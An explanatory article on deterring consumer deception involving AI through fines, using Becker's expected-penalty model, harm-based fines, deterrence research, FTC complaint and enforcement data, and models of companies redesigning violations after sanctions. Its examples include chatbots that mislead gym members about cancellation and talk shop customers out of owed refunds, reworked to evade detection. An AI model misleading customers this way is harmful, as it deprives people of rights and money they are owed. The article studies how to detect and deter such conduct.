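# Deterring deceptive AI with fines: expected penalties, detection and enforcement

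## How an expected penalty is meant to deter deception

Consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive their customers, and in most countries they cover artificial intelligence (AI) like anything else a company sells or uses. A company that breaks them may have to pay a civil penalty, a punishment paid to the state without a criminal conviction. It may also owe redress, money returned to the people it deceived. Whether the threat of these payments deters a company from deception depends on how much it stands to lose and how likely the authorities are to catch it. Economists combine these two quantities in a simple model.

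Deceptive AI covers three different practices. A company may make false claims about an AI product. For example, a start-up might advertise that its AI tutor raises exam results by a full grade when it has never tested the tutor. A company may also use AI to produce false content, as a hotel owner would by having a language model write two hundred glowing reviews by guests who never stayed there. Finally, an AI system may mislead the people it deals with. A gym's chatbot might tell members that they cannot cancel before the end of the year when their contracts let them. In the first two examples someone decided to lie, but the chatbot may mislead members without anyone at the gym having decided that it should, and the gym still profits from the members who stay.

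The business that deals with customers often did not build the AI it uses. A deployer is a person or business that uses an AI system with customers or the public, as the hotel and the gym do. EU law distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it. The start-up with the tutor is a provider, and if it also runs the tutor for pupils, it is a deployer too. A fine can only change the behaviour of a company that expects to pay it, so it matters which of them the law holds responsible.

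### What the deceiver stands to gain and lose

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In Becker's account, offenders have much the same motives as other people but different benefits and costs.

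He wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

where *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the probability of conviction, and U translates money into satisfaction. Someone who is risk-neutral cares only about the average result, so U drops out and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* counts only what the offender earns over and above honest business, the offence pays whenever the gain is larger than *p* times *f*. That product is the expected penalty.

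Take the start-up with the untested tutor. Suppose the false claim brings it $200,000 more profit than honest advertising would. Suppose also that the claim does $300,000 of harm, because besides overpaying, the customers gave up tutoring that would have worked. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the deception comes to light, an agency pursues it and the case ends in a sanction, is 5%. A figure like that can hide several stages. If one such claim in five comes to an agency's notice, the agency opens a case on half of those, and half of the cases end in a sanction, the result is 5%. (The number is an assumption made for the arithmetic.)

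With a 5% chance of being fined, a $1 million fine does not deter the start-up from lying, even though it is five times the $200,000 gain. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the start-up comes out $150,000 ahead on average. To make the lie unprofitable, the fine must exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.05, or $4 million.

The threshold falls slightly if a caught offender must also repay what it gained. It then loses the fine plus $200,000, so deterrence requires 0.05 × (fine + $200,000) to exceed $200,000, which means the fine must exceed $3.8 million. Repayment makes little difference here because the start-up keeps its profit 95 times out of 100. Unless detection is certain, repayment alone could never deter a risk-neutral company, because at worst the company ends up where honesty would have left it.

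The same sum can run in the other direction. Often the size of the fine is public and the detection probability is anybody's guess, and then it is more useful to ask how high the probability would have to be. The break-even probability is the detection probability at which the expected penalty equals the gain from deceiving, and it comes from dividing the gain by everything the offender loses if sanctioned. For the start-up it looks like this:

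| Fine | Break-even probability, fine only | Break-even probability, fine plus repayment of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100% | 50% |
| $1 million | 20% | 16.7% |
| $3.8 million | 5.3% | 5% |
| $4 million | 5% | 4.8% |
| $6 million | 3.3% | 3.2% |

If the true detection probability is below the break-even figure, deceiving pays.

### Why the fine should follow the harm

In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008) base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. If the detection probability *p* is fixed, they put the best fine at *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm. The expected fine is then *p* × *h*/*p* = *h*, so the offender pays, on average, exactly the damage it does. For the start-up, the fine would be $300,000 ÷ 0.05, or $6 million. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

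A company facing such a fine breaks the law only if it gains more than others lose. That is sensible to allow for some offences. Becker argued, however, that fraud makes society poorer even though the fraudster gains what the victim loses, because fraudsters spend time and capital on their frauds. Where fraud is a competitive trade, they spend roughly as much as they take, so the victims' losses are a fair first measure of what society wastes. If an offence always does more harm than it brings gain, and enforcement costs nothing, his analysis leads to penalties high enough to eliminate the offence. The $6 million is therefore a poor guide to how much lying about AI tutors society should tolerate, which is presumably none.

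A fine based on customers' losses is more practical because an agency can usually estimate those losses more easily than a company's private gain. The larger fine also allows for detection being less likely than expected. A $4 million fine no longer deters the start-up if the probability of detection falls below 5%, whereas a $6 million fine still does at 3.5%.

Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of imposing the fine, because an offender who gets caught also causes that expense. If the agency spends $500,000 on the case, the fine rises to $6.5 million. Delay also raises the fine needed to deter deception. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year and pays the fine five years after it gains from the lie, the fine would have to be about $6.4 million, instead of $4 million, to make the lie unprofitable.

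### Replacing detection with higher fines

Investigators, lawyers and courts cost money, while raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker therefore argued that if offenders respond only to the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine, the state can lower the probability, raise the fine in proportion, and get the same deterrence for less money. A 5% chance of paying $4 million, a 1% chance of paying $20 million and a 0.1% chance of paying $200 million all have an expected cost of $200,000. Taken to its limit, the argument favors an enormous fine and a detection probability close to zero. It suits fines better than prison, because a fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else, while a prison term harms the prisoner and taxpayers have to fund it.

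Becker did not think that real enforcement should look like this, and there are several reasons why it cannot.

The most obvious problem with fines is that offenders can run out of money. Polinsky and Shavell treat everything the offender owns as the highest possible fine. If the start-up has $1 million, a $20 million fine can take only $1 million from it. The break-even probability is then 20%, so at 5% detection no fine on the company will deter it. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay or is beyond the reach of those trying to collect. Polinsky and Shavell would use imprisonment only once an offender's wealth is exhausted, and only if the harm prevented is great enough to justify it.

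They also suggest a gentler remedy, punishing the risky act instead of waiting for the damage. Suppose the gym's untested chatbot has a one-in-three chance of causing $900,000 of harm, and the detection rate is 5%. A fine imposed only if the harm occurs would have to be $18 million. A fine for deploying the untested chatbot could be $6 million, because the expected harm is $300,000, and more companies could pay the smaller fine. The model treats a chatbot that misleads people by accident in the same way, with the gym's gain being what it earned from the error plus what it saved by not testing.

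Attitudes to risk also complicate the trade-off between the size of a fine and the probability of receiving it. Becker showed that raising the fine deters a risk-averse offender more than raising the probability by the same percentage, while the reverse is true for someone who likes risk. The owner of a solid family business may well fear a 1% chance of a $20 million fine more than a 5% chance of a $4 million fine, although the expected penalty is $200,000 in both cases. A founder whose company will fold next month without new sales has little reason to care about either, because the company has so little left to lose. Polinsky and Shavell note that very high fines burden risk-averse people who commit the offence anyway, which can make a lower fine better for society overall. It is hard to see why the law should spare anyone this worry in cases of plain deception, but there is more reason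 to spare honest companies that fear being fined by mistake.

Courts may also convict less often when fines are higher. Becker credited a colleague with the point that judges and juries hesitate to convict when the punishment is extreme. If raising the fine from $4 million to $20 million made courts convict one-sixth as often, the expected penalty would fall from $200,000 to about $167,000, and the start-up would go back to lying. Something similar happened in eighteenth-century England, where Parliament had made many lesser crimes punishable by death but the courts seldom carried out the penalty.

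Marginal deterrence means giving an offender who is choosing between two lies a reason not to tell the worse one. A uniform maximum fine removes that reason. Suppose the start-up could go further and invent a clinical-sounding trial with made-up pupils, for a gain of $280,000 and harm of $900,000. The law caps every fine at $3 million, which at 5% detection is an expected penalty of $150,000. Exaggerating nets $50,000 and inventing the trial nets $130,000, so the start-up invents the trial. If the legislature cuts the fine for exaggeration to $1 million and leaves the fine for inventing a trial unchanged, exaggeration nets $150,000 and the start-up chooses it instead. But other companies that stand to gain between $50,000 and $150,000 from exaggerating, and were previously deterred, now exaggerate too. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict between getting offenders to choose the lesser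 offence and deterring offences altogether. Assigning more investigators to the worst deceptions can reduce the conflict, because it raises the expected penalty for those deceptions without changing the fine for smaller ones.

When one investigation can detect many kinds of violation, Polinsky and Shavell's rule sets fines that rise with the harm until they reach the most that offenders can pay. The fines rise more steeply if serious deceptions are also harder to detect. In an example from Ramanambonona's *Crime Deterrence and Damage Repair Mechanisms* (2025), the harm triples and the detection probability halves at each step up in seriousness, so the fines go from 100 to 600 to 3,600. A ceiling well above the fine for a small offence can therefore be too low for an offence only a step or two more serious.

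### Fines that fall on honest companies

Agencies make mistakes in both directions, and both weaken deterrence. Let *a* be the chance that a guilty company under investigation gets off, and *c* the chance that the agency fines an innocent company it investigates. Polinsky and Shavell's condition for deceiving to pay becomes

gain > (1 − *a* − *c*) × *p* × *f*

on the assumption that guilty and innocent companies are equally likely to come under investigation. It is clear enough why letting the guilty off helps deceivers. Fining the innocent helps them too, because it narrows the difference between what lying costs and what honesty costs. With *a* at 20% and *c* at 10%, the fine that deters the start-up goes from $4 million to about $5.7 million.

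The higher fine can also fall on innocent firms, so an honest competitor now faces an expected penalty of about $29,000. If a true claim about its own tutor would earn it $20,000, and it can avoid the penalty by making no claim, it does better to say nothing. This is over-deterrence, in which penalties cause people to give up lawful and useful conduct. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that spending money to decide cases more accurately can be worthwhile for the deterrence alone. In a later lecture, Becker also said that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

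*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), a recent computer science paper, goes further into how enforcement should divide its effort once it makes such mistakes. It models a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and checks some of their claims. Applicants can meet the standard honestly or fake it. In the paper's running example, earning a credential costs 0.6 units, faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking has a total expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, that cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. This is Becker's comparison with the cost of faking added.

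They then allow for mistaken checks. A check that catches a faker with probability *p* also flags an honest applicant with probability α*p*, where α is less than one, so more checking means more false accusations. The lender's decisions are then most accurate at the lowest level of checking that stops the faking. Any further checking only hurts honest applicants, who eventually stop applying. This result assumes that the lender announces its checking policy in advance and sticks to it, and that the chance of getting caught does not depend on the size of the lie. It also assumes that every unqualified applicant has the same cost of faking and no honest way to qualify, and that stopping the fakers improves accuracy by more than wrongly flagging honest applicants reduces it.

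Many combinations of detection and penalty stop the faking equally well. A lender that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed and as little checking as possible, which is Becker's solution. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a planner who counts that harm would check more and punish less. In the version they solve, the best response to a bigger temptation to cheat is more detection with the same penalty.

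The paper is about a firm auditing applicants, so it applies only by analogy to an agency that fines companies. Its argument for more detection also assumes that the harm to a wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty. With α at 10%, 5% detection and a $4 million fine give the start-up's honest competitor a 0.5% chance of being wrongly fined, while 1% detection and a $20 million fine give it a 0.1% chance. The expected loss is $20,000 either way. If harm were proportional to the fine, the two combinations would be equally fair, and the one with less detection would be better because it is cheaper. The argument for more detection therefore holds only if the $20 million fine does more than five times the damage of the $4 million fine. That is plausible for a mid-sized company that could survive the smaller fine but not the larger, and much less plausible for a giant that would survive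 both.

### Whether certainty or severity does the work

In the risk-neutral model, doubling the detection probability deters as much as doubling the fine. Most people who have studied actual offenders think that raising the probability deters more. Becker cited studies of seven felonies in the United States in which crime generally responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence.

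The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and restated his conclusions in a later chapter, *Deterrence*. He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters much less. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the Justice Department, listed this finding first in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), its summary of the review for policymakers.

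Nagin rests the part about severity on five studies that he finds convincing:

- California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had one and had stood trial for a second but came away with a lesser conviction. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
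- Raphael and Ludwig studied Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which brought much longer federal sentences for gun crimes. They compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests and Richmond with similar cities, and found no apparent effect.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at the eighteenth birthday, when adult penalties begin. The drop they found was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
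- Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young people. At the age of majority, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, and there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour.
- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, made many of them pay.

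Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns, in which a short, near-certain punishment deters crime but adding years to an already long one has little effect. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a companion review for economists, likewise reports that lengthening long sentences has at most a modest effect.

That is weaker support for ignoring the size of fines than it may appear, because the studies mostly measure what happens when a heavy penalty gets heavier. A $1 million fine at 5% detection is light enough that lying stays profitable for the start-up, and research on 25-year sentences is little guide to the effect of raising that fine to $4 million. In discussing the trial on unpaid fines, Nagin himself stresses that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant.

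He suggests that certainty matters so much partly because an arrest itself has consequences the law never imposes, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of standing. For companies, the equivalent is lost reputation. The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2025), summarising research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranks likelihood first, then speed, then severity. Nagin is more cautious about speed, because some people would rather get a prison term over with, but he makes an exception for fines, since it is always better to pay them later.

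Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. Research on individual offenders, according to NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, finds that they largely underestimate this probability. If the founder of the start-up believes the chance is 1% when it is 5%, the expected penalty from a $4 million fine seems to be $40,000 instead of $200,000. An agency could therefore strengthen deterrence a lot by making its existing cases better known, without catching anyone new.

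### From street crime to companies

The NYU commentary warns against assuming that findings about burglars and car thieves apply to corporate fines. The most direct test of deterrence in companies is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. It took 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and sorted the interventions into law, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of several treatments.

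Neither punitive sanctions nor new laws had a significant deterrent effect on their own. Regulatory policy did at the company level, but the result did not hold for every type of study or every way of measuring the effect. Only combinations of tools deterred consistently, among companies and among the individuals inside them. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend using a mixture of tools rather than relying on one, and pairing regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry.

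*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and longer review by the same group, covered more than a hundred studies and also found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' article. The criminologist John Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) praised the article's diligence and the number of useful studies it found, but noted that the studies were limited for most of the tests.

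The bigger problem is that the 2014 review pooled studies of "corporate crime", which covers pollution, unsafe workplaces, price-fixing and securities fraud. The reviewers themselves later argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling results is problematic when the subject is so loosely defined. Their search for the 2014 review also ended in the summer of 2012, long before a hotel owner could have a language model write the hotel's reviews. And a study that finds no effect from fines may have looked at fines that were too small. In Becker's model, a penalty below the break-even level should leave a profitable deception profitable, so he would have predicted a null result for many such studies.

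The value of checking for violations does seem to carry over from street crime. Inspections raise the chance of detection, and in the corporate research they deterred violations better than punishment alone, much as the risk of apprehension deterred crime better than long sentences in Nagin's research. The evidence on prison carries over least, since a company cannot go to prison and a fine does not wear a person down over years.

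Companies should fit Becker's model better than burglars do in one respect, because they keep accounts, employ lawyers and can work out what a deception is worth. Polinsky and Shavell extend the theory to companies by treating the company as a principal and its employees as agents. They find that a risk-neutral company behaves as it should if it expects to pay for the harm its employees cause. The company must then pass that incentive on to its employees, but the marketing manager who writes the false claim about the tutor may collect a bonus this quarter and leave before the start-up pays the fine.

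## How often consumer deception is caught

The start-up's 5% detection probability was an assumption. Nobody can measure the real probability, because deceptions that stay hidden can't be counted. Researchers can, however, measure some of the steps that lead to a sanction. A victim has to notice the deception and complain, an agency has to investigate and bring a case, and the case has to end in a sanction.

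### Who notices and who complains

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has sponsored several surveys that ask the public about their experience of fraud, including victims who never contacted any authority. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used the 2005, 2011 and 2017 surveys to find out where victims took their complaints. The 2017 survey had about 3,700 respondents, according to the FTC's tables.

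Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, but most of these complaints never reached an authority. Thirty percent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment firm. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (BBB), one of the private bodies that collect complaints about businesses. A seller that quickly refunds the few customers who object may lower its risk of being caught, since those customers then have less reason to take the complaint further.

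People complain most when they can see that something has gone wrong. Of those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Under 20% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs did. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, but less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. A dieter who loses no weight may blame his own lack of willpower, and a pupil whose marks do not improve with the AI tutor may well blame herself. The start-up's lie is more like the weight-loss fraud than the missing parcel, so 4.8% is probably too high for it.

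In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the FTC, counted victims in nine completed FTC cases using the companies' own customer records rather than people's memories. He compared these counts with the number of complaints about each company in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports from the FTC, other agencies and the Better Business Bureaus. None of the eight cases he was free to name was about AI.

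| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | 12,311,307 | $40–$90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | 2,010,169 | $30–$40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunity) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
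| Guidance (business coaching) | 6,696 | $1,600–$8,000 | 28.8 |
| PHLG (money transfers for imposters) | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

Victims who lost thousands of dollars complained far more often than those who lost less than a hundred. A company that takes a little from each of many people therefore draws few complaints relative to the money it makes. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, all of which the FTC had caught, so complaint rates for deceptions that nobody pursued could be even lower.

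The chance of a complaint also depends on who the victims are. Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents in a zip code rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. He thinks lower social trust is a likelier reason than victims not knowing they had lost money or where to complain, because the gap appeared in cases with large losses as well as small ones. Deception that targets these communities is therefore less likely to draw complaints.

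The FTC has used the nine cases to estimate how much fraud goes unreported. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the agency assumes that its Consumer Sentinel database contains 2.0% of the losses of people who lost less than $1,000 and 6.7% of larger losses. For 2024, the database contained $154 million of the smaller losses and $12.6 billion of the larger ones. Dividing each amount by its reporting rate gives an estimated total of $195.9 billion. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the total would be $31.3 billion.

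The range is wide because people who lost at least $10,000 account for 93% of all reported losses, while none of Raval's cases had an average loss that high. The 2.0% figure for small losses is also shaky. It matches the unweighted average of the six cases with average losses under $1,000, and most of that average comes from the money-transfer case. Without that case, the average falls to about 0.26%, and the estimate for small losses rises from about $8 billion to about $60 billion. Pooling the victims from all six cases gives about one complaint per 1,900 victims.

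Fraud losses reported by consumers rose from over $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, and the number of reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates true losses from online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI. It also measures AI-enabled fraud for the first time, at $6.3 billion. These totals are a poor guide to how often established companies mislead their customers, because about half of the losses reported to the FTC came from investment scams and much of the rest from people impersonating businesses or officials.

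### From a complaint to a sanction

An agency can catch a company even if few of its victims complain. Case B produced only 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, but it had so many victims that the total came to 4,271. A small company can draw far fewer complaints. Suppose the start-up's $300,000 of harm falls on 3,000 customers who lose $100 each. At Anderson's average rate, 144 of them would complain to the government or a BBB. At the rate for weight-loss products, fewer than 30 would complain, and at the rate in Raval's dietary supplement case, about three would.

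The FTC brings few consumer protection cases relative to the number of reports it receives. In the 2025 fiscal year, its Consumer Sentinel database took in more than 9.2 million reports of fraud, identity theft, financial problems and unwanted calls, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That year the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and issued nine administrative ones. It has 583 full-time positions for consumer protection, 69 of them in the division for advertising practices. The whole agency, which also enforces competition law, employed 1,225 people in 2025, down from 1,292 in 2024, by the FTC's count. Congress has since cut its funding from $425.7 million to $383.6 million for 2026.

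Many FTC fraud cases begin with consumer reports or rely on them for evidence, but even a large number of complaints can lead to few cases. The FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2025, and has brought 175 enforcement actions over such calls in its history (FTC, 2026). Some investigations stall because the evidence is abroad. To obtain it, the FTC may have to hire foreign lawyers and ask a foreign court for help, and some countries don't allow evidence-gathering before a lawsuit begins.

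The last stage seems to be the easiest. In fiscal 2025 the FTC obtained 49 permanent injunctions and orders in court and finalised 11 administrative orders. These numbers are not a success rate, since many of the orders ended cases from earlier years, but they suggest that the agency does not often lose. However, an order does not always involve a large payment. Fourteen court judgments imposed civil penalties totalling more than $1 billion, but $1 billion of that came from a single settlement with Amazon over Prime subscriptions, which was not an AI case.

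Multiplying the stages together requires some guesswork, so the table gives two sets of assumptions for the start-up. The first row draws loosely on the complaint rates above and the last on the FTC's orders. The middle two rows are guesses.

| Stage | Attentive agency | Overstretched agency |
|---|---|---|
| Enough customers notice and complain to reveal a pattern | 80% | 20% |
| The agency investigates | 20% | 5% |
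| It brings a case | 50% | 30% |
| The case ends in a sanction | 95% | 90% |
| **Detection probability** | **7.6%** | **0.27%** |

The start-up gains $200,000 from its lie. If the probability of detection is 7.6%, a fine of about $2.6 million would make the lie unprofitable, but if it is 0.27%, the fine would have to be about $74 million. Neither set of assumptions is outlandish, so an agency that sets a fine by dividing the gain by the detection probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

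The FTC's caseload offers a rough check on the detection rate. The agency began 49 consumer protection cases in the year. If that was 5% of deceptive companies, and each case concerned a different company, there would be only 980 deceptive companies in the United States. If there were 5,000, which is also a guess, the FTC's share of the detection probability would be about 1%. State attorneys general and private lawsuits raise the total, but an agency can bring only a limited number of cases, so the probability falls as the number of deceptive companies grows.

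### What an auditor's collapse revealed

Securities fraud, in which companies deceive their investors, offers a better way to estimate how much deception goes undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old frauds and expose them before anyone could blame the new auditors too. Investors and journalists also looked harder at these companies.

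Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared frauds exposed at former Andersen clients, which faced extra scrutiny, with frauds exposed at other companies. As an invented example, suppose that extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 9 in 100 former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 3 in 100 comparable companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of it. The share could be lower, because even a suspicious new auditor can miss fraud. From the real data, the researchers estimated that about one-third of fraud is caught and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

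The comparison depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If Andersen attracted or tolerated more fraud, that would explain some of the difference, and the ordinary detection rate would be higher than it appears.

A third is also likely to be too high for a small company that deceives consumers. Large listed companies have audited accounts, and investors, journalists and thousands of employees who may notice fraud. The start-up has a founder, a few staff and no outside auditor checking whether the tutor works. In addition, the study counts frauds that come to light, whereas the detection probability here counts only those that are also sanctioned. Consumer deception can be easier to catch when every customer receives some evidence of it, as happens when a company bills people without permission, but customers of a company that exaggerates what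 its AI can do often receive none.

### What AI changes

AI can make deception harder for its victims to notice. If a chatbot falsely tells a gym member that she cannot cancel before December, she will probably keep paying. A fake hotel review looks like an ordinary review to the person reading it. When a chatbot gives each customer a different answer, two customers who compare their answers may not find a pattern, and an investigator who asks the same question may get the truth. A Georgetown Law report (2026) lists the inability to monitor algorithmic systems among the structural obstacles to enforcement.

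Even people who use an AI product every day may be unable to tell whether it works. The company Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found it was only 53% accurate. Customers bought the tool because they could not tell whether AI had written a text, so they were unlikely to discover how often the tool was wrong.

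Agencies can also use AI to read millions of advertisements or query a chatbot thousands of times without waiting for a complaint. Network Law Review's *Computational Antitrust*, a survey of 25 competition agencies, found that the most common specific use of such tools was to detect bid-rigging, where companies secretly agree who will win a contract. Bids come in a standard form, and collusion can leave statistical traces in them. Misleading claims are less uniform, and someone still has to establish whether a claim is false.

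An agency that looks for deception only where it found deception before collects more data about those places and learns little about the rest. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies this feedback mathematically. In the model, past data become worthless to an agency that considers only the present. An agency that also monitors in order to learn has a reason to keep watching, which lowers the rate of violations. This is a reason for consumer protection agencies to spend some effort on products that have drawn no complaints, such as AI tutors whose customers blame themselves for poor results.

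### When a sanctioned company redesigns its deception

In practice, a company caught deceiving consumers can change its deception just enough that the agency has to discover it again. Becker's model leaves this out because it ends when the company pays the penalty. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a company that chooses whether to do harm. If the regulator detects and sanctions the company, the company can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator must then detect the modified version.

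Because there is a limit on the sanction, the model has three Markov perfect equilibria. These are stable outcomes in which each side's choices depend only on the present situation and neither could do better by choosing differently:

- In *full compliance*, the company never starts.
- In *harm until recognition*, it deceives until the regulator catches it and then stops.
- In *persistent redesign*, it pays each sanction, modifies the violation and carries on.

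In a simplified example with invented numbers, a shop earns $20,000 a month from a chatbot that talks customers out of refunds they are owed. Each month, the agency has a fixed chance of detecting this and imposing the maximum legal fine of $100,000. After being fined, the shop can spend $60,000 to rework the chatbot so that it misleads people in a way the agency has not yet learned to recognise. The shop values money next year as much as money today.

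| Monthly chance of detection | Earnings before detection | After the fine | After the fine and a redesign | What the shop does | Fines in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 | Redesigns every time | About 6 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | Redesigns every time | About 12 |
| 15% | $133,000 | $33,000 | −$27,000 | Stops after one fine | 1 |
| 25% | $80,000 | −$20,000 | −$80,000 | Never starts | 0 |

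At a 5% monthly chance of being caught, each version of the chatbot lasts 20 months on average and earns $400,000, which more than covers the next fine and another redesign. If the agency doubles the chance to 10%, it catches the shop twice as often and handles twice as many cases. The shop still makes money on each version on average, so it never stops, and customers lose as much as before. The shop gives up after the first fine only if the chance is above 12.5%, because a version earning $20,000 a month then brings in less on average than the $160,000 cost of a fine and a redesign, and above 20% it does not start.

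This mechanism explains the main result of Jin and colleagues, that AI monitoring can move a company from "persistent redesign" to "harm until recognition", but only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. Below the threshold, better monitoring can increase enforcement work without reducing harm. An agency in that position would look more effective if it reported only its growing number of cases, even though consumers were no better off.

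The threshold rises if the company also uses AI. If a language model can rewrite the chatbot's script for $20,000 instead of $60,000, the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 16.7%, and the shop that used to stop at 15% keeps redesigning. A larger fine lowers the threshold. If the maximum were $300,000, the shop would not start even at 10%, because an average version would earn only $200,000. More detection and higher fines can substitute for each other much as they do in Becker's model, as long as the law allows the higher fine and the company can pay it.

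Jin and colleagues add that human review limits how much deception is caught. Suppose a program screens 100,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and the agency's staff can check 1,000 of those it flags. The program flags 90% of the deceptive advertisements and 5% of the honest ones, which makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 false positives. If staff check flags at random, they find about 154 deceptive advertisements. Raising the detection rate to 99% increases this only to about 167. Keeping the detection rate at 90% but cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% increases it to about 476, with no extra staff. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Redesigns make the bottleneck worse because each one puts a company that staff have already dealt with back in the queue.

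The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detecting a violation from recognising a new pattern of conduct. When agencies learn new patterns slowly, companies can keep redesigning their conduct. The article is mainly about competition law but extends its argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where there is less doubt about what is illegal. It argues that agencies should adapt faster, and that frustration with case-by-case enforcement does not automatically justify broad rules set in advance.

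The model is theoretical and uses no measurements, so it cannot show where the threshold lies for the FTC or any other agency. It may also understate the risk of redesign. The FTC's order against Workado prohibits any misleading claim about how well its products work, so replacing "98 percent" with another false figure would breach the order. Someone still has to watch for breaches of such orders. In 2001 an FTC order barred the owner of Gravity Defyer, a shoe company, from deceptive advertising. In 2022 the agency sued, alleging that the company's claims that its shoes relieved pain violated that order, and in 2025 the owner settled for a $175,000 civil penalty. In fiscal 2025 the FTC reviewed over 360 matters, with about 1,700 defendants, to check that the defendants were obeying its orders.

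### Raising the chance of detection

Making it easier to complain may be the cheapest way to catch more deception. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. More reports help catch billing tricks and missing goods, but not deceptions that customers never notice.

Employees often do notice deception. The engineer who built the AI tutor, for example, knows that nobody tested it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who exposed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays for a lot of healthcare, and people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales take the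 difference as evidence that payment encourages whistleblowing. But healthcare may also differ from other industries in how much its employees see, or in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

If people who exposed consumer deception were paid a share of the fine, small fines would bring small rewards. An engineer promised 20% of a $1 million fine would get $200,000, which may be worth the risk to their career, but would get nothing if the case ended in an order with no payment. In a start-up with four employees, the founder would also probably know who reported the deception. Rewards therefore work best at large companies facing large penalties, which already have the most people watching them.

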